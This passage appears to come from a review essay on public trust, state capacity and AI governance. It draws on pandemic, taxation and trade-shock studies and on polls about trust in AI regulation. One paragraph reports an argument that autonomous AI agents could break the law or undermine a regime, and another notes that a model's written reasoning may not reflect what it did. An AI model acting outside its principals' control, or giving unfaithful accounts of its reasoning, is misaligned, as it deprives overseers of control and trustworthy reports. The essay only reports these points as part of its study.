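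*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the fiscal effects of automation in European Union countries. In its main scenario, automating public services saves money but shifts income from wages to capital, which these countries tax less heavily. The lost tax exceeds the savings in all but two member states. The model assumes full employment, so job losses would probably make the shortfall worse. A government in this position would depend more on its remaining taxpayers and have less money to support the unemployed.

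### How much depends on future AI

The full argument holds only if AI and robots can replace people in almost every part of the economy, the army and the civil service, and no country has systems that can do this. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that labour's share of US national output has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century.

Cheaper surveillance and automated casework require much less. A US government inventory begun in 2023 soon listed over 1,000 uses of AI, most of which helped officials process data, make predictions or reach decisions. Bullock and colleagues found that the inventory did not yet include agents that completed varied and complex tasks by themselves.

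The public could lose influence well before AI replaced every worker. Power engineers whose work AI could not do might still win concessions by striking, while redundant office workers would have no labor to withhold. The government could buy off the engineers and neglect the rest. In an autocracy, replacing soldiers and police might be the decisive change, because the government most needs their loyalty.

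In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' show society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. These accounts include feedback that worsens the danger, but leave out the conflict and political organisation that might slow it. People also respond to what they expect AI to do, so resistance could begin before most of the job losses. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing the problem would be enough, because competition would keep pushing firms and states to automate. Both views could be right about different periods. Workers have the most power to resist while employers still need them, but they may not see the danger as urgent until much of that power has gone.

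Replacing people with machines could also leave a government less secure. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous agents could break the law or undermine an authoritarian regime, and that they lack the loyalty and sense of sacrifice on which such regimes rely. The regime would also face more redundant and disaffected citizens. AI can free a ruler from dependence on human soldiers only if the ruler can control it. Otherwise, the ruler depends on the system or the company that built it.

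### Elections, courts and ownership

Pensioners show that people can have political influence without a job. Elected governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But pensioners live in countries whose economies still depend on other people's work, and an entire electorate whose work was not needed would be in a weaker position. Kulveit and colleagues fear that elections could continue while politicians increasingly relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. Drago and Laine still think democracy is probably necessary to escape the intelligence curse, because they expect autocracies with labour-replacing AI to succumb to it.

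Courts could protect the right to vote, order a company to disclose its records or stop an agency from using an unlawful system. Their power depends on officials carrying out their judgments and on judges and citizens understanding the law. Kulveit and colleagues think the law would become harder to understand if AI wrote and interpreted much of it.

Shares in AI companies could give people an income when they no longer had wages. Norway's oil fund is worth over 1.7 trillion dollars, or more than 300,000 dollars per person, and a government could set up a similar fund for AI shares. The fund would strengthen the public only if ministers could not withhold payments from their opponents. It might also make advanced AI harder to control, since voters who lived on the companies' profits would have a reason to oppose an order to halt a dangerous model.

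Governments would have to create such protections early. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI, argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. It overstates the oil comparison by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child survival. The advice doesn't depend on that claim, because people can bargain for a share of AI profits more easily while the state still needs their work.

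### Decisions the public cannot understand

People could keep their votes and a good income and still be unable to judge what their government was doing. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of legitimate government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. To test the assumption, Rost imagines a superintelligent AI with binding authority over a limited area of policy.

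Under several theories, this AI would have no right to rule. Rawls held that governments must justify their power with reasons citizens can follow, and citizens might not be able to follow the AI's reasons. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas wanted laws to come from discussion among free and equal citizens, and the AI could not join that discussion even if it explained itself perfectly. The philosopher Philip Pettit considers people unfree whenever someone has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that power is used kindly. Citizens who could not tell whether an AI's decisions were arbitrary could not effectively contest them. The AI's superior knowledge would not give it a right to rule either, because expertise alone does not give anyone authority over others.

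Raz's test is easier to pass, because people can benefit from following an authority without understanding its reasoning. But they must still be able to assess its record. Voters could see whether unemployment had fallen under the AI's policies, but they might have no way to tell whether those policies would cause a disaster in 30 years.

Rost applies six tests to the imagined AI, covering legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct it, freedom from domination, limits on its remit, and resilience. The AI structurally fails four of them. Better institutions might limit its remit and make the arrangement resilient, but Rost thinks the problems of public reasons and domination need new political theory. The safeguards would also tend to fail together. A parliament, a court and an auditor normally provide separate checks, but all three fail if none of them can follow the AI's reasoning.

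This is an argument about normative legitimacy. People might still believe in a government's right to rule, and cooperate with it, even if they could not follow its decisions, especially if their lives were improving. Few people today understand how a central bank sets interest rates, but legislators and outside economists can assess its work, and parliament can change its powers. If a superintelligence made the decisions, there might be nobody able to check them on the public's behalf.

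A milder version of the problem can arise without superintelligence. People are more willing to accept a bad result when they get an explanation they can understand, and a benefits office cannot give one if it does not know why its software stopped a payment. An official with the power to investigate and reverse the decision would help if she could find out how the software reached it. Some models can write out their reasoning step by step, but Bullock and colleagues note that researchers are still studying how faithfully those steps reflect what the model did.

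## Evidence from epidemics, taxation and earlier economic shocks

In an epidemic, a government needs millions of people to stay at home, report symptoms or accept a vaccine, and it cannot watch them all. So if public support adds to a state's capacity, the effect should be easier to see there than almost anywhere else. COVID-19 reached nearly every country within months, which let researchers compare how states with very different publics coped with the same virus.

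### Trust and infections in 177 countries

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared 177 countries and territories from 1 January 2020 to 30 September 2021. It tried to explain why they differed in infections per person and in the infection-fatality ratio, the share of infections that end in death. It estimated 988 infections per 1,000 people in Afghanistan and 1 per 1,000 in China, while deaths per 1,000 infections ranged from 0.49 in Singapore to 16.56 in Portugal.

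The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated these figures because official counts missed many infections. It modelled them from reported cases, hospital records, deaths and antibody surveys, and corrected for deaths that governments had not reported.

The researchers first adjusted the outcomes for differences that governments mostly cannot change. For infections, these were season, altitude, income per person, population density and likely past exposure to related coronaviruses. For the fatality ratio, age was the most important and explained about 47 per cent of the variation between countries.

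They then tested 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society against the adjusted outcomes, one at a time. With that many tests, chance alone would produce one or two significant results at the usual 5 per cent threshold, so they divided that threshold by 28 and accepted only results with a p-value below 0.0018.

The researchers measured trust in government by combining responses to questions about confidence in the government from two international polls, and used statistical estimates for countries that lacked data. They measured trust between people as the share of respondents who agreed that most people can be trusted.

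Countries with more trust in government or more trust between people had fewer infections, both in the first ten months and over the whole period. Trust in government accounted for 7.4 per cent of the variation in infections, trust between people for 16.5 per cent and income for 4.2 per cent. About 60 per cent remained unexplained.

The researchers also calculated how many fewer infections there would have been if these relationships were causal and every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, which they placed at about the 75th percentile. Infections worldwide would have been 12.9 per cent lower with Danish levels of trust in government (95 per cent uncertainty interval 5.7 to 17.8) and 40.3 per cent lower with Danish levels of trust between people (24.3 to 51.4). Adding the two figures would probably count some infections twice, because each calculation left out the other kind of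 trust.

The larger figure for trust between people fits Levi's point that compliance depends on what people expect others to do, but it suggests that the government's standing matters less. Trust between people was lowest where inequality and corruption were high. Someone who lives in a crowded flat and cannot afford to miss work is more likely to catch the virus for reasons that have little to do with trust.

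### Outcomes that trust did not predict

Neither kind of trust predicted the infection-fatality ratio. This makes sense if trust mainly affects whether people avoid infection, since their chance of surviving it depends much more on age.

The results for people's movements fit less well with the idea that trust made people obey. The researchers used smartphone data to find the largest fall in movement in each country during 2020 or 2021. They report larger falls in less corrupt countries but no such result for either kind of trust, even though staying at home when asked is the most obvious thing a trusting public would do. The measure is crude, because a short lockdown enforced by the police could produce a very large fall, and phone data do not record whether people wore masks or washed their hands.

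The evidence on vaccination supports the argument better. Among richer countries, where vaccines were easier to get, those with more of either kind of trust had vaccinated more of their people by the end of September 2021. But higher vaccination rates cannot explain why trusting countries had fewer infections in the first ten months, before vaccines were widely available.

Some of the association may reflect reverse causation, because the polls on trust date from 2017 to 2021 and some people answered after seeing how their government had handled the virus. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* describes its analysis as exploratory and not designed to identify causes, so the 12.9 per cent figure is not a forecast of what a campaign to build trust would achieve.

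### Why preparedness scores predicted so little

Before the pandemic, the World Health Organization ran the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary review of a country's ability to prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. The Global Health Security Index scored and ranked countries on similar abilities. Neither these ratings nor their components had a meaningful association with infections or the fatality ratio, and neither did measures of health-care capacity. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored low but had low adjusted rates of infection and death.

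The researchers suggest that the scores failed to account for poor leadership and dysfunctional politics. Their other results give this explanation little support, since they found no significant link between infections and government effectiveness, state fragility, electoral democracy or populism. Corruption was the only measure of government that predicted infections. But general ratings of a government may miss how its leaders behave in a particular crisis.

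Poor data could also hide the benefits of preparation. A country with good laboratories finds more of its cases and records more of its deaths, which makes it look worse than a country that misses them. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) found that better-prepared countries had more complete data. The Lancet researchers used a model to correct for under-reporting, but the model had the least data where records were poorest.

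A year earlier, in *BMJ Global Health*, Ledesma and other colleagues had reported a different result for the Global Health Security Index. After adjusting for each country's age structure, they found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. Researchers can avoid modelled deaths by using only countries with good records, but this excludes much of the world. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, which required continuous monthly death records, could include only 59 countries.

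The evidence that trust matters does not show that preparation is unimportant. The preparedness scores failed to predict which countries would have the fewest infections, which is a reason for caution about rankings of countries' readiness for AI. But the scores were designed to find gaps in a country's defences, and a laboratory may be useful even if the number of laboratories is a poor predictor of how a government will perform.

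### Obeying the rules during Ebola

The Ebola epidemic of 2014–15 killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. Liberia's government imposed a night curfew, banned public gatherings and told people not to wash the bodies of their dead. These orders were unusually intrusive for a state that had played little part in most people's daily lives.

*Public Health and Public Trust* (Blair, Morse and Tsai, 2017) surveyed 1,572 people in Monrovia, the capital, between 6 December 2014 and 7 January 2015. Interviewers visited randomly selected households in 78 neighbourhoods, and 95 per cent of those approached took part. Only 24 per cent said they trusted the government, and 73 per cent called it corrupt. The researchers scored each person's trust from 0 to 6 and compared people at the ends of the scale, adjusting for education, income, neighbourhood and other differences.

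| | Least trust | Most trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Reported behaviour** | | |
| Always obeyed the ban on gatherings | 74% | 91% |
| Kept chlorinated water at home | 74% | 85% |
| Avoided physical contact | 80% | 89% |
| Always obeyed the curfew | 87% | 95% |
| Used hand sanitiser daily | 43% | 50% (not significant) |
| **Support for policies** | | |
| Night curfew | 61% | 91% |
| Ban on gatherings | 76% | 97% |
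| Travel restrictions | 56% | 72% |
| Burial by government health workers | 49% | 63% |
| Cremation of infected bodies | 18% | 24% (not significant) |

Trust affected people's support for the curfew more than their obedience to it. The gap in support was 30 percentage points, while the gap in obedience was 8, and most of the people who trusted the government least said they had obeyed. Fear of Ebola or of the police may have kept them indoors. A distrusted government can evidently get widespread compliance in an emergency, though the people who disobey still matter when each of them can infect others.

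Ignorance does not seem to explain the difference. The most trusting people could name slightly fewer ways of catching Ebola than the least trusting, and 67 per cent of them wrongly believed that it spreads before symptoms appear, compared with 57 per cent of the least trusting. Blair and colleagues suggest that distrustful people may have looked harder for information elsewhere. People who trusted the government understood the disease no better, but they followed official advice more closely, which helped because the advice was good.

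The survey relied on people's own reports, and those who trusted the government may have been more reluctant to admit breaking its rules. But trust in international aid organisations, which 73 per cent of people expressed, was not associated with greater compliance. This suggests that reluctance to admit breaking rules does not fully explain the link between compliance and trust in government. If the link arose only because some people are generally trusting or like to please interviewers, trust in aid organisations should have predicted compliance too.

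In the survey, which took place four months after the epidemic had peaked, people who had suffered hardships during it trusted the government less, especially if they had seen bodies lying in the street awaiting collection. Blair and colleagues think this could become a vicious cycle in which distrust leads people to break the rules, and the resulting infections cause more hardship and distrust. But because they surveyed people only once, they cannot tell whether the hardship or the distrust came first.

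Success can raise trust in the same way. Arthur, Horng and colleagues (2022), in *Community trust of government and non-governmental organizations during the 2014-16 Ebola epidemic*, note that trust in Liberia improved towards the end of the epidemic, as infections fell. In eastern Sierra Leone, many people at first resisted a new Ebola treatment centre. Richards, Mokuwa and colleagues (2019), in *Trust, and distrust, of Ebola Treatment Centers*, found that patients and their families later saw it more favourably, largely because of direct experience of the disease.

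### A randomised trial before an epidemic

A trial in 254 government clinics in Sierra Leone happened to provide a much better test (Christensen, Dube and colleagues, 2020, *Building Resilient Health Systems*). The researchers finished their last survey in June 2013, eleven months before the country's first reported Ebola case.

They had randomly divided the clinics into three groups. In the first, residents saw a scorecard of their clinic's performance, met the staff to agree on improvements, and met them again over the next nine months to check on progress. In the second, clinics competed for an award, and the winners received a letter of commendation and a plaque or wall clock. The third group carried on as before. No clinic received extra medicine or equipment.

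Both schemes made people more satisfied with their clinics and about 7 per cent more likely to use them when ill. In places with community meetings, 38 per cent fewer children under five died.

When Ebola arrived, areas around the clinics in the two schemes reported about 62 per cent more suspected cases than areas around the other clinics. This was most likely because more sick people came forward, not because more people had Ebola, since the share of tests that came back positive was the same in both groups. Areas in the schemes didn't have more laboratory testing or specialist Ebola facilities either. About one in seven of the patients who reported there died, compared with one in four elsewhere. Christensen and colleagues roughly estimate that the extra reporting cut the number of people each patient infected by 19 per cent.

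The trial provides strong evidence that a government's actions before a crisis changed how people behaved during it, but weaker evidence that trust was the reason, because the clinics themselves may have improved. Christensen and colleagues calculated how much a rise in the perceived quality of care would increase reporting, but their method assumes that the schemes affected reporting only through people's perceptions. In the 2021 published version, they conclude that the better health outcomes partly reflect better care, so if people went to the clinics because they trusted them more, that trust was justified.

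The trial also concerned confidence in a local clinic. A villager could trust the nurse and still despise the president, so we cannot infer from the trial what would happen if the state became more legitimate. Such schemes also do not work everywhere. An earlier trial of community monitoring in Uganda cut child deaths by 33 per cent, but a later, larger one had weak effects, possibly because child mortality had already fallen by about half.

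### Taxing people for the first time

In the trial in Sierra Leone, cooperation followed better services. In an experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the state instead began by demanding money from people it had given very little.

In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, Weigel studied the first citywide property tax campaign in Kananga, a city of about a million people. Before 2016, owners were supposed to go to the tax ministry and pay, but almost nobody did, and only about 40 per cent of people had heard of the ministry. The provincial government then sent collectors door to door in randomly chosen neighbourhoods, where they wrote a taxpayer number on each house and asked for the tax. Most owners owed about two dollars, roughly a day's income for the median household. The main analysis covers 356 neighbourhoods.

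In the neighbourhoods that collectors visited, 11.6 per cent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 per cent elsewhere. These payments raised property tax to almost 5 per cent of the province's revenue. The government rarely punished people who did not pay, but 62 per cent of respondents thought it probably or certainly would punish a neighbour who refused.

Weigel then measured whether people tried to influence the government. They could attend a town hall meeting or put an anonymous evaluation of the government in a box in the city centre, and doing so cost the average participant about a day's household income in transport and time. The share of people who did at least one of these was about 5 percentage points, or 31 per cent, higher in taxed neighbourhoods. The effect did not appear to fade over the following months.

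People who paid the tax were no more likely to take part than those who did not. Many speakers at the meetings wanted public services before they would pay. One complained that the government was doing nothing about the erosion threatening local neighbourhoods, and asked, "so why should we pay?" Weigel thinks the evidence fits bargaining best, because being asked for money gave people something to withhold.

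The campaign also improved people's opinion of the government. People in taxed neighbourhoods thought it collected more revenue, lost less of it to theft and had a greater responsibility to provide services. The state's effort to collect tax therefore changed what people believed about the state, which is the reverse of trust increasing capacity. Weigel found a little evidence for the latter in a companion study, where people who already viewed the government favourably were slightly more likely to pay, as were those who expected punishment if they did not. But he had not randomly varied people's opinions, so this comparison is much less reliable than the main experiment.

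Information can raise compliance without any change in trust. In *Local Elites as State Capacity*, Balan, Bergeron and colleagues describe another experiment in a Congolese city, where either state agents or local chiefs collected the tax. The chiefs, who could use their knowledge of the area, achieved 3.2 percentage points more compliance and 43 per cent more revenue than state agents did, although they also took more bribes.

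If taxing people makes them more politically active, they might participate less in a state that came to rely on taxes from AI companies instead. However, Weigel's experiment introduced a tax, and people who have been voting and protesting for generations might continue even if the state stopped taxing them.

### Threshing machines and Chinese imports

Job losses differ from an epidemic because the government cannot end them by getting everyone to follow a rule for a few months. In August 1830, farm workers in Kent began smashing threshing machines, which had taken over their winter work of beating grain from the stalk. The unrest spread across much of southern and eastern England. Known as the Captain Swing riots, it is the best-known case of violent resistance to a labour-saving machine in the English countryside.

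In *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements to identify which parishes had the machines. Those parishes were about twice as likely to see riots. Farmers might have bought machines in places that were already troubled, so Caprettini and Voth also used differences in soil. Heavy soil favoured wheat, which suited the early machines, and farmers could not change their soil. This analysis also indicated that the machines caused unrest.

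The effect was smaller where workers could find other jobs, and larger where enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms, had already made them poorer. Parliament had authorised many enclosures, so they may also have weakened labourers' acceptance of its authority. This is hard to distinguish from the effect of lost income, because the study did not separately measure what labourers thought of the government.

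The state eventually restored order, largely by force. The government hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. It could suppress the riots without the rioters' support, but this was a grim way to absorb disruption, and it did nothing to replace the lost winter work.

American workers who were hurt by Chinese imports after 2000 could vote. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) compared parts of the United States whose industries faced more or less competition from China. It used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to separate the effect of Chinese competition from problems that began in the United States.

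Between 2000 and 2016, areas more exposed to imports became relatively more likely to elect Republicans to Congress and moved towards the Republican candidate in presidential elections. Exposed majority-white counties became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, while exposed majority-minority counties became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. Autor and colleagues call the evidence for a political realignment strong but not definitive.

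Both studies show what an economic shock did to politics, but neither measures the effect of prior public support, because neither compares equally exposed places that started with different levels of trust in the government. That comparison would need surveys of trust in each area from before the shock. There were none in 1830, and most national surveys of Americans include too few people from any one county to measure trust there. Votes are a poor substitute, because a person may vote against the government while fully accepting its right to rule.

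The studies show that material circumstances matter a great deal. In England, the availability of other jobs nearby reduced rioting, and this effect didn't require people to think better of the government. An employment office facing redundancies from AI should probably spend money on helping people find work before spending it on explaining its actions.

### What carries over to AI

The epidemic studies are most relevant when managing AI depends on many people cooperating. If fraudsters were using cloned voices to empty bank accounts, a government might ask everyone to adopt a new identity check. Each person who ignored the request would remain a target for the fraudsters, much as each person who broke the ban on gatherings in Monrovia could help spread the virus. More people would probably cooperate if they trusted the government, though most might do so anyway to protect themselves.

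Self-interest would give people much less reason to comply with many other AI rules. Someone who obeyed a curfew reduced her own risk of Ebola, but an employer who tests hiring software for bias mainly protects the applicants, and may then have to replace the software. Trust might matter more for compliance in such cases because fear matters less, but none of these studies tested a rule whose benefits went almost entirely to other people.

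The trial in Sierra Leone offers the most practical lesson. A health ministry could randomly choose some hospitals to hold regular meetings where staff report problems with AI systems and learn what the ministry did about earlier reports. If those hospitals reported more faults than the others, and independent checks showed that their systems were no worse, the meetings would have improved reporting. The ministry would have to start the meetings before a serious failure, as the clinics in Sierra Leone did.

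Governments fighting Ebola also knew broadly what people should do. With AI, officials may not know which precautions work or whether a new system is dangerous. Trust makes people more willing to follow advice, including bad advice, so high compliance would help less when officials are unsure what to advise.

These studies provide almost no evidence about controlling the few companies that build the most advanced AI systems. In Kananga, a property tax was worth collecting even though only about one owner in nine paid it. But if four of the five leading developers obeyed an order to stop training a dangerous kind of model, the fifth could still build it.

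Public support could still matter indirectly, by making ministers more or less willing to confront that company. The study of Chinese imports is the closest evidence for this, since it shows that an economic shock can change who holds office. After a wave of job losses, voters could remove the ministers who would have backed the inspector, or elect others who had promised to be tougher.

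## What surveys and experiments show about public trust in AI governance

A government facing mass redundancies or a defiant AI company would want to know how much public trust it could rely on. Pollsters now measure this trust in dozens of countries, but they ask several different questions, and a government can score well on one and badly on another.

### Trust in one's own country to regulate AI

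The most direct evidence is in Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025), which reports a spring 2025 survey of people in 25 countries. Across those countries, a median of 55 per cent had a lot of trust or some trust in their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively, and a median of 32 per cent had little or none.

The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024 to January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). Their full results, in *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), include how many people thought that current laws and safeguards were enough to make AI safe. The table shows those answers alongside country figures from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025), which are in the first two columns of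 percentages.

| Country | Trust their country to regulate AI | Little or no trust | Think current safeguards are adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 4% | 73% |
| Germany | 70% | 20% | 33% |
| United Kingdom | 57% | 30% | 33% |
| Sweden | 55% | 29% | 26% |
| United States | 44% | 47% | 29% |
| Japan | 41% | 39% | 23% |
| Greece | 22% | 73% | 35% |
| China | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | 69% |

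The two surveys questioned different people, so small differences between the columns mean little, but some of the gaps are large. Most Germans trusted their country to regulate AI, yet only a third thought the existing safeguards were adequate. People can believe their government is able to regulate AI and still think it has more to do. In Greece, a larger share of people were satisfied with the safeguards than trusted the country to regulate AI. One possible reason is that Greece's main AI law comes from the European Union, which 38 per cent of Greeks trusted to regulate AI.

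People can also report high trust without having thought much about AI. Only 46 per cent of Indians told Pew Research Center that they had heard or read even a little about it, but 89 per cent trusted their country to regulate it. Many of those who did must have been expressing general confidence in India or its government. India was also the only country in the Melbourne survey where fewer than half (48 per cent) said that AI needed regulation. In Finland, 86 per cent said it did, and only 23 per cent thought the safeguards were adequate. A minister would therefore find it easier to justify a strict new rule in Finland than in India, where it might be easier to do nothing.

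Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) has the newest international figures. The survey covered 13,696 adults in 12 countries, most of them middle-income, between 8 February and 13 May 2026. About eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with roughly four in ten or fewer in Chile, Colombia and Peru. About a quarter or more of people in Malaysia and Colombia were not sure.

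A median of 43 per cent in these 12 countries trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35 per cent for the United States and 34 per cent for the European Union. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reported a median of 27 per cent for China across 25 countries the previous year. No country appears in both surveys, so the difference does not show that China's reputation improved. The 2025 survey included most of the large Western democracies, where few people trust China.

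The Melbourne survey also asked how confident people were in their government to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. In Norway, Singapore, India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and China, between 65 and 90 per cent had at least moderate confidence, while in the United States, Japan and Greece, half or more lacked confidence. This question is about the state as a user of AI rather than as a regulator. A benefits claimant might trust officials to inspect a technology company but not want them to use the company's software to decide her claim.

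### How much of this trust is about AI

Easton's worry that questions about trust partly measure approval of incumbents applies to surveys about AI regulation. In most of the 25 countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI. Trust in foreign regulators follows the same pattern. In Turkey, 57 per cent of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. Few respondents can have studied American AI policy closely enough for that to explain such a large gap.

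In 19 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were also more likely to trust their country to regulate it. The difference in Greece was 35 percentage points. People who expect little harm from AI have less need of a good regulator, so their trust might not last after a serious accident.

In the United States, trust in the country to regulate AI follows party politics. In March 2025, two months after a Republican president took office, 54 per cent of Republicans and people who leaned Republican had at least some of this trust, compared with 36 per cent on the Democratic side. Democrats were again more sceptical in February 2026, and Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) presents this as a change from earlier surveys. If trust moves between the parties in this way, much of it is specific support, in Easton's terms, and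 a regulator could lose many of its supporters after an election without changing anything it does.

### What Americans said in 2026

In the February survey, 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly (The Next Web, 2026). In March 2025, 47 per cent had expressed little or no trust, but the earlier question was about the United States as a country and offered "not sure" as an answer, while the later one was about the government. The change in wording could account for some of the difference.

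The February survey sampled 5,119 adults and had a margin of error of 1.6 points. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 3 per cent, which accounts for everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Pollsters can weight a sample to match the population's age or education, but they cannot be sure that people who refuse surveys trust institutions as much as people who answer them. If refusers are more distrustful, public confidence is even lower than the survey found.

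In a poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 May, CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked whether US government policy would make sure people use AI in appropriate ways. Two-thirds thought it certainly or probably would not. Republicans were divided, while most Democrats and independents were sceptical. Large majorities also thought AI companies were promoting the technology to gain power and replace workers.

In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half gave that importance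 to competing with China.

The same poll found that 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. The Democratic Party did not benefit much, since about four in ten people trusted neither party on the issue and only about half of Democrats thought their own party was better on it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 57 per cent of voters said the administration did not take the risks of AI seriously enough, and 54 per cent said the same of Congress.

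### Wanting rules without trusting the regulator

Many Americans want the government to regulate AI but doubt that it will do a good job. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 21 October, 66 per cent wanted more regulation and 12 per cent wanted less. Navigator also publishes advice on political messaging, so its choice of questions calls for some caution, but the result is in line with the other polls. Majorities in both parties wanted more regulation, as did 62 per cent of people who often use AI.

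In October, 66 per cent wanted more regulation, and in February, 67 per cent lacked confidence in the government. If both figures had come from a single poll, at least 33 per cent of people would hold both views, because the two shares add up to 133 per cent. The real overlap is probably larger, since Democrats are both keener on regulation and more sceptical of the government.

This combination is not irrational. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that the government was going to let AI companies do whatever they wanted. She distrusts the government because it does not regulate, so a stricter one might win her over, much as tax collectors in Kananga improved people's opinion of a state that had previously asked them for nothing. Polls group her with people who think officials are incompetent and people who think officials should not regulate AI at all,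 although the three groups would react quite differently to a new law.

Some people probably want rules mainly because they distrust AI companies. Their support gives a government permission to act but not much goodwill if it makes mistakes.

Others want a different regulator. When Navigator asked people to choose the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48 per cent included independent experts from outside the government and the industry. A third chose a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, 21 per cent chose an international organisation, and the same share chose AI companies. Seventeen per cent trusted none of the options. Independent experts can fine a company or search its premises only if the state gives them the power to, so they would depend on the government that many of their supporters distrust.

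These polls are better evidence of how Americans rate their government's performance than of whether they would accept its decisions, because none of the questions measures legitimacy.

Survey results may also overstate how much pressure politicians feel. The share of people who put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 21 per cent in October, but 61 per cent chose inflation and the cost of living. A politician could ignore a view that most voters hold if few of them would change their vote because of it.

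### Whom Americans would trust to run advanced AI

Most of these polls ask about AI in general, but Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked about the most capable systems. They surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by RAND, an American research organisation. When asked how important it was for a responsible body to monitor and oversee AI that rivals or exceeds human abilities, 48 per cent of respondents gave the maximum score of 10, and 78 per cent gave at least 6. The question described the overseer as responsible, which probably raised the scores.

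The survey then asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. They could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common answer. More than half of those who chose another option picked one of the two partnerships, even though 72 per cent of the whole sample had rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10.

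Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but a respondent could equally choose it after considering and rejecting every institution on the list. Someone with no opinion might come to trust a new regulator, while someone who rejected every institution has already decided not to. Managing and operating an AI system is also different from regulating it. A respondent might want a partnership to run the most powerful models and the US government to inspect them, but the question allowed only one answer.

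The researchers fitted a multinomial logit model, which estimates how a person's characteristics change the odds of choosing each option instead of "none of the above". For a multinational partnership, the coefficient on the importance of monitoring was 0.208, so each extra point in a person's rating of that importance multiplied the odds by about 1.23 (*e* to the power 0.208). With the other factors in the model held constant, someone who rated monitoring at 10 had about 2.8 times the odds of someone who rated it at 5.

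The same five-point difference multiplied the odds of choosing the US government by about 1.7, and the odds of choosing private firms by about 0.6. So the people who cared most about monitoring leaned towards public bodies, especially international ones. Concern about Chinese leadership in AI, by contrast, raised the odds of choosing the US government or private firms but had no significant effect on support for a multinational partnership. These are associations within one survey, and they do not show that making people more worried about AI would increase their support for international governance.

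Everyone in the survey answered the same questions, with only the order of the options randomized, so the results cannot show how much the choice of overseer affects people's acceptance of a rule. An experiment would describe one rule to everyone, such as a suspension of a popular AI tutor, and randomly change who imposed it. Researchers could test the effects of fair procedure and compensation in the same way, by telling half the respondents that parents had been heard before the decision, or telling half that the company would refund subscriptions.

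The Melbourne survey is only weak evidence about fair procedure. About 84 per cent of people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if humans could correct, override or challenge its decisions. That fits Tyler's research, but almost every safeguard on the survey's list got between 82 and 86 per cent, which suggests people approve of safeguards in general. The answers also do not show whether a claimant who was actually refused would accept the decision because she had been able to challenge it.

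### When people hide their opinions

All these figures are reliable only if people tell pollsters what they think. Where criticising the government is dangerous, high reported trust may partly reflect fear. Hiding one's real views in this way, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, misleads the government as well as foreign researchers, because ministers who see only contented answers may not learn that people are losing patience until protests begin.

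Researchers can avoid the problem with a list experiment, which lets people reveal an opinion without any individual admitting to it. Suppose they want to know how many people in a country trust the government to regulate AI. They randomly divide 2,000 people into two groups, give each group a list of statements, and ask each person only how many are true for them. The first group's list has three harmless statements, such as "I drink tea most days". The second group's list adds "I trust the government to regulate AI".

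If the first group agrees with an average of 1.60 statements and the second with 2.22, the difference is 0.62. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often, so the difference must come from the added statement. This gives an estimate that 62 per cent of people trust the government. If 90 per cent of a third group say they trust it when asked directly, about 28 per cent of people appear to say they trust the government when they do not.

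This protection costs precision. With 1,000 people in each group, and standard deviations of 0.9 and 1.0 in their answers, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9²/1,000 + 1.0²/1,000) ≈ 0.083,

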